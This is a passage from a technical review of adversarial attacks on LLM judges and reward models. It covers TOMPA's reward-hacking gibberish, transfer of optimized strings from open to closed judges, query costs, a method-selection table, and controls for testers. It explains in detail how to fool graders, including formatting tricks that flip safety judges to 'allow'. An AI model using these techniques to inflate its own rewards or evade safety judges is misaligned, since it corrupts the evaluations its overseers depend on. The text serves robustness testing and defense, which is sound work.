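
| Text scored | Llama-based: mean reward | Llama-based: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean reward | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
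| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The random strings were 2,048 tokens long, the same length as the attacker's longest responses, so length and strangeness alone do not explain the high rewards. Repetition might, because the successful texts repeat a few fragments many times and the random strings don't. Random fragments repeated to the same length would be a useful further control, as would successful texts with their tokens shuffled.

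The published examples mix code-like words with scraps of several languages. In the single-token experiment, code fragments were among the lowest-scoring answers for one Llama-based reward model. That experiment used a different model and question, but the contrast suggests that a token's score on its own poorly predicts its effect in a long sequence.

### A jump near the end of the response

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the identity-mapping responses and scored the shortened versions with the Llama-based model. The shortest versions received negative rewards, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average reward was about +7, still well below GPT-5's. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised it above +30.

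They conclude that the reward depends on the length of the sequence. The ending could matter just as much, because the reward comes from the final hidden state and cutting off the end of a response changes which tokens come last. Training also scored only complete responses, so it did not optimize the first 1,792 tokens to score well on their own. Removing the first 256 tokens instead of the last 256 would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the ending.

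A limit of 1,792 tokens would have stopped these responses, but an attacker who knew the limit could train with it in place. A tester should score each sequence at the exact length the real system accepts, since a shortened copy may look harmless.

### Whether ordinary training would reach such text

Li and colleagues argued in *AdvJudge-Zero* that a policy in training would never produce the kind of gibberish that gradient searches find. TOMPA doesn't show whether they were right, because it differs from ordinary training in two ways.

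The first is the remapping, which makes TOMPA's policy produce gibberish from its first response, so training can start improving that gibberish immediately. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers and would have to drift into gibberish, perhaps through text that scores worse than those answers.

The second is the lack of a penalty for drifting from ordinary text. Developers often subtract such a penalty from the reward, based on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues give the formula for the policy that this training aims at. With β as the strength of the penalty, it is

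new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high reward can therefore outweigh a tiny starting probability, but only if β is small enough.

TOMPA's numbers give a sense of scale. Its best gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. If ordinary answers score about as well as GPT-5's, one particular gibberish text of n tokens, with a starting probability of 1 in pⁿ, becomes as likely as all of them together when its perplexity is

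p = e^(26.3 / (β × n))

For n = 2,048, this gives:

| Penalty strength β | Highest perplexity at which the gibberish wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | about 380,000 |

With the two stronger penalties, only very predictable text could win, such as a single fragment repeated many times, but with the weakest, almost any text could. The calculation is rough because it treats one exact text in isolation, when many similar texts might score equally well. It also describes the end point of ideal training, which a real run may never reach. Developers often rescale rewards, so values of β from different projects may not be comparable.

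TOMPA still weakens the claim by Li and colleagues. A permutation replaces each token with exactly one other, so if the permuted text repeats a few fragments, the policy's original text must repeat too. The policy had therefore almost certainly stopped producing ordinary prose before the permutation was applied.

Experiments without a remapping have mixed results. Adv-RM's policy found the gibberish that the 70-billion-parameter model rewarded, but its objective encouraged it to find unusual text. Tiwari and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training, with the smaller Skywork model that 100 optimized tokens had fooled. The policy's reward rose above 0.8 during training while its accuracy stayed at or below about 4%, yet it wrote elaborate, flawed solutions, not gibberish. When the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward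 fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain.

No one has run TOMPA's training on the same reward models without the remapping, once with a penalty and once without. Until someone does, developers should treat gibberish as a possible outcome of training on a reward model, especially with a weak penalty.

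## Carrying a sequence from an open judge to a closed one

The company behind a closed judge may not let outsiders query it, or may become suspicious of someone who submits thousands of nearly identical answers. An attacker can instead run the search on an open judge and submit the resulting sequence to the closed one. In published tests, transferred sequences have raised some judges' scores close to the maximum, barely changed others, and in several cases lowered the score.

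### The procedure

1. Choose an open judge as the surrogate, and give it a grading prompt as close as possible to the target's.
2. Search for a sequence on the surrogate with any of the methods already described.
3. Settle on the final sequence and its length using only the surrogate and texts that the search did not use.
4. Add the sequence to a response and submit it to the target.

Step 3 matters because picking the best of several sequences on the target is itself a search. If each of 20 sequences has an independent 5% chance of working on the target, the chance that at least one works is 64%. Anyone who reports a successful transfer should therefore state how many sequences they tried on the target.

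### Conditions that may help

Sequences should transfer best between closely related models. The best evidence on judges comes from AdvJudge-Zero, where Li and colleagues tested Omni-Judge, a verifier based on Llama 3, with two pools of strings. At least one string from the pool for other Llama models fooled it on 99.1% of questions. For the pool from other model families, the figure was only 30.4%, although that pool had more than twice as many strings.

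For Qwen3-30B, the family made almost no difference (99.4% against 98.3%). When the researchers removed every string that contained a chat marker, an answer heading, a verdict word or an unusual symbol, the rate for strings from other families fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. This suggests that the family mattered little for Qwen3-30B because ordinary words were enough to fool it, whereas Omni-Judge's weakness was to formatting. Strings of ordinary words are probably the better candidates for a closed judge, since an outsider may not know its special markers and its interface may strip them out.

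A similar grading prompt should also help a sequence transfer, but there is little evidence for this. Raina and colleagues based the prompts for the surrogate and the targets on the same published ones, so they changed only the model. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt in their null-model experiment but kept the same judge. A real attacker may have to guess both the model and the prompt, which neither experiment tested.

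An attacker can also optimize one sequence against several surrogates at once, so that it can't depend on the quirks of any single model. Zou and colleagues did this with jailbreaks, but neither Raina and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried it on judges. The AdvJudge-Zero pools combine strings found separately on different models, which gives the attacker more strings to try but doesn't make any one string more general.

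Shorter sequences may transfer better too, and here Raina and colleagues do have results.

### From FlanT5-xl to three other judges

Raina and colleagues tried the phrases they had found using FlanT5-xl on GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with no further search. The table gives the average rank of a response that ends in the four-word phrase. Without a phrase, the average rank is 8.50 on SummEval and 3.50 on TopicalChat.

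| Task | FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 1.03 | 9.48 | 10.46 | 2.30 |
| SummEval, consistency | 1.71 | 7.63 (one word) | 10.07 | 7.82 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 1.07 | 3.79 | 2.98 | 1.09 |
| TopicalChat, continuity | uncertain | 1.86 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

The continuity phrase raised scores from all three target models. The phrase for overall quality on SummEval raised the average score given by Llama-2-7B from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83.

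Raina and colleagues write in their abstract that transferred phrases can make unseen judges give maximum scores whatever the text. The only result close to that was GPT-3.5's on continuity, where a single word raised the average score from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number grades, so at least 85% of the responses must have received a 5. The highest averages for the other two targets, on any task and at any phrase length, were 4.44 for Llama-2-7B and 3.30 for Mistral-7B.

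Mistral-7B's score of 3.30 for altered responses was still enough for an average rank of 1.23, because its scores for unaltered responses averaged only 2.01. The attack therefore succeeded by the standard of a leaderboard, where only the order counts, but it would have failed in an exam with a pass mark of 4.

Raina and colleagues suggest that more powerful models resist transferred phrases better when they assess a general attribute such as overall quality. GPT-3.5's results on TopicalChat fit that suggestion, but Llama-2-7B showed the opposite pattern on SummEval, where the phrase for overall quality worked and the one for consistency barely did. Each attribute also had its own phrase, so the results can't separate the effect of the attribute from that of the wording. Testing the continuity phrase on a judge that grades overall quality would help separate them.

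A judge's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. On SummEval, GPT-3.5 marked down summaries that ended in stray words, as a judge that agrees well with human graders might be expected to do. But the phrase fooled GPT-3.5 most on continuity, which was the tested quality where its scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.577.

Phrases optimized for pairwise comparison had at most a mild effect on both FlanT5-xl and the other judges. Raina and colleagues did not run comparisons on GPT-3.5 because of the cost, so their experiment does not show how a closed pairwise judge would respond.

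### Two identical tables

The continuity results may be unreliable because the appendix to *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* contains identical tables for FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5. At least one of the tables is wrong.

The wrong one is probably FlanT5-xl's, since the numbers look like averages of GPT-3.5's whole-number grades over the 48 test dialogues. An average of 48 whole numbers, rounded to two decimals, can take only about half of the possible two-decimal values. All 30 numbers in the table are among those values, but several of FlanT5-xl's scores for overall quality on the same dialogues are not.

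The trend also suggests that the doubtful scores came from GPT-3.5. The average falls from 4.85 with one word to 4.32 with four, whereas in the other FlanT5-xl scoring results a longer phrase never lowered the average. The rise from 3.02 to 4.85 on GPT-3.5 is therefore probably correct. The true continuity scores for FlanT5-xl seem to be missing, since the main text repeats the doubtful ones. Without them, we can't tell how much of the phrase's effect was lost in the transfer to GPT-3.5.

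### When to stop adding words

On TopicalChat's overall quality, the surrogate's score kept rising while scores on two of the targets fell. These are the average scores:

| Words in phrase | FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 3.61 | 3.40 | 1.60 |
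| 4 | 4.63 | 2.36 | 3.09 | 1.61 |

With three words, the phrase raised the score GPT-3.5 gave by about a point. Adding the fourth word lowered the score below what the response received with no phrase. Raina and colleagues suspect that longer phrases begin to fit the peculiarities of the surrogate, FlanT5-xl. An attacker who watched only FlanT5-xl's scores would have had no warning of the drop and would have submitted all four words.

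An attacker can use a second open judge as a check. Llama-2-7B's score also fell at the fourth word, so an attacker who had tested each length on it would have stopped at three. But the same check would have misled the attacker on SummEval. With four words, Llama-2-7B's score for overall quality was at its highest, while GPT-3.5's was below its starting score.

The effect of length also depends on the task. For continuity, one word worked best on GPT-3.5 and three words worked best on Llama-2-7B. A tester should therefore try every length and report all the results to find out whether a closed judge is vulnerable, but fix the length in advance to estimate an attacker's chances. For continuity on GPT-3.5, the first approach gives 4.85 and the second gives 4.32.

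### From a small judge to a larger one

AdvJudge-Zero shows that strings can transfer to a much larger model that gives a different kind of verdict. Li and colleagues took strings that had made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer Yes and tried them on LMUnit-70B, which grades responses from 1 to 5. They tested 100 responses that human preference data marked as the worse of a pair. The share scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% without a string to 80.9% with one, averaged over the strings.

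Initially, 62.3% of the responses scored below 4, and the strings raised a net 69% of those to at least 4. The best string, four tokens long, brought every response to at least 4. This is a best-case result, because the researchers could identify that string only by testing it on LMUnit-70B.

This shows that a weakness found through Yes or No verdicts can carry over to numerical grades. But LMUnit-70B is also a Llama model, so the result is evidence of transfer within a model family. It also covers only one target, whose weights are public.

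Transferred strings also work less well when the attacker has to keep the original answer. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to wrong answers, at least one string in the pool fooled Omni-Judge on 58.1% of questions, but none fooled Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR or Master-RM. Those two judges had each accepted about 10% of the wrong responses on MATH when the response was only the string.

A verifier that resists transferred strings may still be vulnerable to other strings. For example, forged reference answers fooled General-Verifier on MATH. The same kind of forgery worked on only one of 100 GSM8K questions, so even an attack written to suit a judge's own prompt may depend heavily on the subject. Li and colleagues have not run their search on General-Verifier itself.

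Sequences found on other models fooled Omni-Judge far more often than sequences from a search on Omni-Judge itself. A tester with full access to a judge should therefore try sequences from other models too.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* has the broadest test on closed judges. It covers three handwritten attacks and one optimized by a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate texts and keeps the most effective. The open judges were two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.2-3B, and the closed ones were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An attack counted as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict.

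| Attack | Open judge to open judge | Open judge to closed judge | Directly on closed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 58.3% | 35.2% | 44.3% |
| Instruction hidden in relevant text | 61.0% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Plain instruction | 62.6% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Rare words, then an instruction | 50.5% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Genetic search transferred best to the closed judges, but it beat the best handwritten attack by only 2.7 points. With 200 trials, a rate of about 35% has a margin of error of ±6.6 points, roughly twice the published margins. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that sequences optimized on an open judge fool closed judges more often than handwritten attacks do.

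The transfer test used only attacks that had already worked on an open judge, and 35.2% of them also fooled a closed one. Genetic search worked in 68.1% of attempts on the open judges, so about 24% of all searches would have produced a text that fooled both. The 35.2% figure is more relevant for a single submission, because an attacker can discard the failures before submitting anything.

The wording of the handwritten attacks doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the surrogate can only show which responses they work on. Attacks that had worked on an open judge succeeded on the closed ones slightly less often than the same attacks used directly. On this evidence, success on a small open judge is almost no guide to which responses will fool GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

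Transfer between the two closed judges was no more successful, at 31.8% for genetic search. The null model's prefix, optimized by search on one version of GPT-4, also failed almost completely on GPT-3.5.

### Using several judges as a defense

Defenders can exploit weak transfer by using a committee of different judges, because an attack then has to fool most of them. In the same study, committees took a majority vote on verdicts and the median of scores. Genetic search succeeded in 26.8% of attempts against five judges of mixed architecture and in 19.3% against seven.

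Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If a sequence fools each of seven judges 35.2% of the time, independently of the others, it fools at least four of them about 20% of the time. At the 58.3% rate found between open judges, it would fool at least four 68% of the time, so the vote would be worse than a single judge. Voting helps only if a sequence fools each judge less than half the time, so a developer should measure the transfer rate between the judges before relying on a committee. Voting would also help less if the judges shared a weakness, because they would tend to fail together.

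### Judges from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a test of transferring an optimized token sequence from an open surrogate to a closed judge released in 2025 or 2026. Li and colleagues left proprietary judges out of the AdvJudge-Zero experiments. RobustJudge's attack on PAI-Judge used the scores the service returned, so it wasn't a pure transfer test.

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty for the attacker. FlanT5-xl and the judges on which Li and colleagues ran AdvJudge-Zero give their verdict immediately, so the search only has to influence the next token. A reasoning judge first writes a long analysis, during which the sequence's effect could persist or the judge could identify the answer as wrong. The strings that Zhao and colleagues tested rarely fooled the reasoning model o1, but they had picked those strings by hand rather than through a search.

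Reasoning ability alone does not reliably protect a judge. In the RobustJudge tests, seven attacks succeeded in 75.2% of attempts against DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and in 71.3% against GPT-4o. After adjustment for quality, the attacks raised DeepSeek-R1's scores by an average of 5.6 points out of 10 and GPT-4o's by 1.2. These averages combine all seven attacks, so they don't show the effect of transferred token sequences alone.

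Al Masoud and colleagues describe a simpler token-level attack on judges that check text for unsafe content. It inserts emojis, which changes how the judge's tokenizer splits words. Researchers tried it on ten judges, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and the reasoning model o3-mini. Detection of unsafe text fell by up to 12% overall, but on one open judge, ShieldLM, it fell from 71.9% to 3.5%. A result from one open judge could greatly overstate how vulnerable other judges are.

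The closest match to the full procedure on recent closed judges involves images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports an attack that alters an image's pixels to raise the grade a judge gives it. The researchers optimized the changes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and submitted the images to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores rose on both models under every grading protocol. The strongest competing method was unstable and often lowered scores, by about 2.3 points in one test on GPT-5. Text sequences might transfer less well, because gradient search is far better suited to changing pixels by tiny amounts than to swapping whole tokens.

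For text, the strongest recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies with reasoning judges as the reward. Given enough training, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled the stronger judges gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1. How well the reasoning judges worked as rewards depended on whether they had learned from the reasoning of a stronger "gold-standard" judge. An attacker might likewise train a surrogate to imitate a closed judge using that judge's reasoning, but providers often hide it. The trained policies could also shape their entire responses, while a short optimized sequence changes only a few tokens.

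## Choosing a method by the access and queries available

Published searches against a judge have taken from about 256 judge calls to millions. A judge call is one run of the judge on one input, either on the tester's own hardware or through a service. The table lists what each attack needs and what one search produces.

| Attack | Access during the search | What the attacker must know | Judge calls per search | What one search produces |
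|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy word search | Log-probabilities | Sample texts and the quality judged | 3.2 million | A phrase for any response |
| JudgeDeceiver | Weights | The question and the judge's prompt | About 610,000 | A sequence for one response to one question |
| Null-model random search | Log-probabilities | The judge's prompt and sample questions | 256 to 7,680 on GPT-4, 131,072 on Llama 3 | A prefix for every question |
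| AdvJudge-Zero | Probabilities of several hundred next tokens | The judge's prompt and sample questions with answers | 69,000 | Hundreds of strings or more, each for some questions |
| Fill-in word swaps | Scores | The prompt being answered | 12,500 on average | An edited version of one response |
| TOMPA | Scores | Sample prompts | 80,000 per pass through the prompts | A model that writes gibberish for any prompt |
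| Adv-RM | Scores, plus a second reward model | Sample prompts | Not reported (192 GPU-hours) | A model that writes a bad response to any prompt |
| Single-token scoring | Scores | One prompt | 128,000 or 256,000 | The reward of every one-token answer |

None of these attacks needs the real competing responses. JudgeDeceiver generates stand-ins, and the others use sample responses or don't involve a competitor.

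### How the totals come about

The greedy search takes 20,000 words × 40 texts × 4 rounds, or 3.2 million calls, but the size of the vocabulary is uncertain. Raina and colleagues say only that their words come from NLTK's English list, which has about 236,000 entries in full. Searching all of them would take about 38 million calls. Their pseudocode grades only one response per article in each round, which would halve either total. Comparing in both orders would double the number of calls.

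Shortlisting words reduces the number of calls far more than any of these details. Using a cheaper grader to choose 100 promising words, as in the speaking-test attack, reduces the same search to 100 × 40 × 4 = 16,000 calls.

JudgeDeceiver's total is the least certain. Each round tests B altered sequences, each with the attacker's response in every position. Shi and colleagues report up to 600 rounds and two positions, but the first version of their paper doesn't state B. With the 512 that Zou and colleagues used for jailbreaks, the search takes

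600 × 512 × 2 = 614,400 calls

plus 1,200 gradient computations. This assumes one set of stand-ins. A second set would double the cost of every round after the search adds it, while an early success would end the search sooner. Training with four candidates instead of two also doubles the number of positions and makes each prompt longer.

This is less than the greedy total, but it covers only one response to one question. Ten questions would take about 6 million calls, while a single greedy phrase can be used for all ten.

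GCG can require far fewer calls when the target is a binary verifier. For their perplexity comparison, Li and colleagues searched for three-token strings with 128 candidates per round and at most 50 rounds, so each attempt took at most 6,400 calls. They restarted from random symbols until they had 70 successful strings.

For the null model, the total is steps × questions × orders. Zheng and colleagues used these settings:

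| Judge and benchmark | Steps | Questions | Orders | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 384 | 10 | 2 | 7,680 |
| GPT-4, Arena-Hard-Auto | 96 | 8 | 2 | 1,536 |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 64 | 4 | 1 | 256 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8,192 | 8 | 2 | 131,072 |

MT-Bench has only one order because the judge grades a single response. Counting two orders in the other rows is an interpretation, because Zheng and colleagues write that they summed the losses over questions and positions, but their pseudocode shows only a sum over N judge prompts. If N already counts both orders, the pairwise totals are half as large.

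AdvJudge-Zero takes about 34,500 runs to generate its candidates and another 34,500 to check them. The appendix describes checking every candidate on all 50 questions, which would take about 1.7 million runs. But the reported total and the pseudocode are both consistent with checking each candidate once, on the question that produced it. A string's rank therefore depends on how often the model generates it as well as how well it works.

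Testing the resulting strings can take far more calls than finding them. For Llama-3.3-70B, trying all 936 strings on the 12,000 test prompts from MATH would take 11.2 million calls, about 160 times as many as the search. A tester can avoid most of these calls by shortlisting the strings that worked on the most questions during the search. That count had a correlation of 0.71 with a string's success rate on new GSM8K questions. But results from a shortlist will understate how well the whole pool can fool the judge.

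TOMPA uses 64 × 8 = 512 scores per training step. Zhang and colleagues don't report the total number of steps, but each pass through their 10,000 training prompts takes about 156 steps and 80,000 scores.

### From calls to computing time

AdvJudge-Zero takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 processor with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which is about 29 to 38 judge runs per second. At that speed, the 3.2 million calls of a greedy search would take about a day, JudgeDeceiver around five hours per question, and the long null-model search about an hour. These estimates are rough because longer prompts take more time and the greedy search originally ran on a smaller judge.

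Counting calls is a poor way to estimate the compute used by attacks that train a model. Each of TOMPA's responses can be 2,048 tokens long, so one step can involve generating and scoring a million tokens. A greedy search, by contrast, processes a short text and needs only the next-token probabilities.

### Hiding the weights or the probabilities

Without the judge's weights, an attacker can't compute its gradients. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) points out that GCG uses the gradient only to filter the possible token swaps. The attacker can instead filter them with a surrogate model's gradients or at random, and can still choose among the remaining swaps by loss if the judge returns log-probabilities.

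JudgeDeceiver's verdict loss also uses the probability of a whole sentence chosen by the attacker, while a commercial interface usually reports probabilities only for the tokens the model generates. An attacker would have to rely instead on the one token that names the winner, and would need the judge to print that token near the start of its reply.

Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. That would stop an attacker from generating AdvJudge-Zero's candidates on the target, because the search needs up to 300 next tokens. The limit would hardly affect the null-model search, because when the prompt allows only two verdicts, both are usually among the top few tokens, even if one is very unlikely.

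Hiding log-probabilities altogether affects the searches unequally:

- Greedy search can use printed grades instead. One text gives it only five possible values, but the average over 40 texts can take 161 values between 1 and 5. The search can therefore still detect a word that moves a few grades. With 20,000 words there would be many ties, so it would probably find a weaker phrase.
- The null-model search depends on how often its starting text already wins. On GPT-4, the handwritten text won 64.2% of comparisons when only verdicts counted, so the search could still have counted wins out of 20. On Llama-3-70B, where the text never won, it would have had nothing to follow.
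- AdvJudge-Zero can take its candidates from an open model and keep those that get a Yes from the target. The attacker loses only the logit gap, which the method uses to break ties in the ranking.
- TOMPA and the fill-in swaps never used log-probabilities. A provider could round the rewards, but TOMPA would stop learning from a prompt only if all eight responses rounded to the same number.

An attacker can also get more from a plain success or failure than these searches do. *Learning to Inject* presents an attack on AI agents. Random suffixes almost never succeed against these agents, so a search that uses only success or failure can't tell which failed suffixes are closer to working. The attack instead trains a model with a reward that compares each suffix with the best one so far. The experiments tested agents rather than judges, but they suggest that hiding log-probabilities is not a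 complete defense.

### Limiting queries

If a service allows 1,000 calls a day, the null-model search for MT-Bench would finish on the first day and the one for AlpacaEval 2.0 in eight days. Editing one response with fill-in swaps would take about 13 days, one pass of TOMPA's training 80 days, and the long search used on Llama 3 about four months. The full greedy search would take almost nine years.

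A limit like this would therefore stop searches that start from nothing, but not short searches that improve a good handwritten text. It also makes estimating hidden probabilities slow. Sampling each verdict 20 times would raise the number of calls for AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7,680 to 153,600, which would take five months.

Query limits do not stop an attacker who searches on a surrogate and submits the result once, or one who writes the attack by hand. Limits per account are also weaker if one person can open several accounts.

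### Keeping the prompt or the questions private

Keeping the prompt private matters most when the attacker has no access to the real judge. JudgeDeceiver needs the prompt's full text to compute its gradients, and the null model's forged text copies the prompt's layout. An attack built from only a paraphrase may still be nearly as effective, as in the null-model test with rewritten templates.

An attacker who can query the real judge can search without seeing its prompt, because the service adds the prompt to every submission. Greedy search and random search adapt to the hidden prompt automatically. However, the attacker can't write a starting text that imitates the prompt.

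Keeping the questions private stops JudgeDeceiver and the fill-in swaps, because both tailor the text to one prompt. It does little against the other attacks, which search on sample questions and produce something that works on new ones. AdvJudge-Zero's strings fall in between, since on average 36.8% of those found with one question set also worked on at least one other, but only 10.0% worked on all four.

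### Choosing an attack for a test

1. Write down what a real attacker could do: what the judge returns, how many queries the service allows, and whether the attacker can replace the whole response or only add to it. The last point can change the result completely. AdvJudge-Zero's strings fooled Qwen3-4B on every MATH question when they replaced the response, but on only 10% in a smaller test that placed them after a wrong answer.
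2. Run the attacks that need no search. These include an empty response, the ten master keys and the strongest handwritten forgeries. With 100 questions, the master keys take 1,000 calls. If one of these attacks already succeeds, the judge needs repair before a search can add much.
3. Choose a search from the table below, according to the kind of judge and the access available.
4. Add strings found on other models, which take few calls to try.
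5. Test the best results on new questions, in both orders if the judge compares responses.

| Kind of judge | With weights | With log-probabilities | With scores or verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | Greedy word search, then GCG from the best phrase | Greedy search over a shortlist, or random search | Greedy search over a shortlist, using average printed grades |
| Pairwise comparison | JudgeDeceiver | Random search from a forged layout | Forged layout, with random search if it already wins sometimes |
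| Binary verifier | AdvJudge-Zero, then GCG | AdvJudge-Zero strings from open models, ranked by the probability of a Yes | The same strings, ranked by the number of Yes verdicts |
| Reward model | Fill-in swaps, then TOMPA | Does not apply | Fill-in swaps, then TOMPA |
| Learned metric | Minimum risk training | Does not apply | Minimum risk training |

The recommendations for reward models are the same in both columns because gradients gave no advantage over fill-in swaps in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues. For absolute scoring, the tester should have GCG keep the best phrase found so far, since the default settings made good phrases worse.

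Binary verifiers include judges that enforce safety rules. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reports using harmless-looking formatting symbols to change a judge's decision from block to allow. Tests of such judges should include formatting symbols even if the real system removes special chat markers.

The table is for testers who want to know what a deliberate attacker could achieve. If the judge will supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the tester also needs a short training run, as General-Verifier's failures in training showed. Such a run takes 8,000 judge calls, fewer than most of the searches. Li and colleagues report that each training condition took about three hours on four H100 processors.

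A tester who has the judge's weights should use them, even when real attackers won't have them. If the strongest search fails with full access, that is better evidence of robustness than if a search fails with access only to scores. But the tester should not report full-access results as the risk from an outsider, who might need far more queries or have to rely on sequences transferring from another model.

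### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that one search, with its settings, did not find a working string for the judge and prompt tested. If the final string fails on all 100 test questions, its true success rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of independent trials. This limit applies only to that string and to similar questions, so strings the search never tried might still work.

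A single search can miss many strings that fool the judge. When Li and colleagues repeated the AdvJudge-Zero search with a different random choice of questions, 38% of the strings they found for Qwen2.5-7B were new, as were 63% of those for Llama-3.2-3B. A tester should therefore repeat a failed search with different random choices and several starting texts.

Training runs need repeating for the same reason. On GSM8K with the unhardened Qwen3-30B judge, three runs in ten collapsed. At that rate, a tester who does three runs has a 34% chance of seeing no collapse.

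The loss during the search helps explain why a search failed. If it was still falling when the search ended, the search was too short. If it never changed, the starting text may have been poor, or the judge may not have returned enough information to guide the search. If it fell on the search questions but the string failed on new ones, the search probably used too few questions. A failure is good evidence that this method can't fool the judge only after several long searches from different starting texts have leveled off without success.

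A programming error can make a judge look robust, so every test also needs a positive control, an attack that should succeed if the test works. This can be the same code run on a judge with a known weakness, or a different attack on the same judge, as when Li and colleagues forged reference answers for General-Verifier. They also confirmed that it still accepted 99% of correct MATH answers in that test. Without this check on correct answers, a judge that answers No to everything would appear perfectly robust.

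## Measuring whether the judge was really fooled

A badly designed test can also make a judge look easier to fool than it is. The judge may have been wrong before the attack, or the string may have given it the right answer. Controls that catch these errors usually take far fewer judge calls than the search.

### The judge's accuracy before the attack

An attack fools a judge only if the judge would have been right without it. LMUnit-70B, for example, gave 37.7% of rejected answers a grade of 4 or more even without an attack string.

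Mistral-7B is a more extreme case. In the experiments by Raina and colleagues, its absolute scores for overall quality on SummEval had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for FlanT5-xl and 0.53 for GPT-3.5. The transferred phrase slightly lowered Mistral-7B's scores, but this is poor evidence that it resisted the attack, because its scores barely tracked quality to begin with. Its correlation on TopicalChat was 0.52, so a tester has to measure a judge's accuracy on the task being tested.

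Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured four judges' errors before attacking them. These judges decide whether a chat model's response to a harmful request is harmful. Gao ran them on 596 responses, each labeled by three people, and treated the majority label as correct. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The "flagged" column is calculated from precision, recall and the share of responses that people labeled harmful, which was about 45%.

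| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | Verdicts changed by at least one of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 100% |

Accuracy alone would not have shown how poorly the last judge, Qwen2.5-3B, performed. It agreed with the human majority on 57.1% of responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 55%.

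Gao attacked only responses that both the human raters and the judge had called harmful, so every changed verdict was a new error. The four attacks in the table keep the harmful text and add something harmless, such as an opening sentence that refuses the request. The 100% figure for Qwen2.5-3B is based on only 16 responses, because the model had missed nearly all the other harmful responses before the attacks.

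A 20-token suffix found with GCG, a gradient search, changed the HarmBench classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 responses (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%). The harmless additions, which serve as a control, rarely changed this judge's verdict, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the suffix's effect.

### Correcting for a second judge's errors

Testers sometimes use a second, automatic judge to decide whether an attacked response is really bad, and that judge makes errors too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with

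true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge does not flag. The tester estimates both from a human-labeled sample. For the HarmBench classifier, the reported share is 0.528, the sensitivity is 0.974 and the specificity is about 0.84. The formula gives 0.368 / 0.814, or 45%, which matches the human labels.

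Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported share by the precision. This gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier but less than 3% for Qwen2.5-3B, because it does not count the harmful responses that a judge misses.

The full formula also gives imprecise estimates for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J², where J is the formula's denominator. For Qwen2.5-3B, J is about 0.05, so the formula multiplies any sampling error in the reported share by roughly 19.

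The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on attacked text as on the labeled sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It collected 6,642 human labels for responses to jailbreak attacks, and on a balanced subset, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance. The labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out many easy cases and probably makes the judges look worse than they would on all responses. Even so, a tester should draw the labeled sample from attacked responses. Agreement between judges can't replace the labels, because on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong.

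### Counting many strings as one attack

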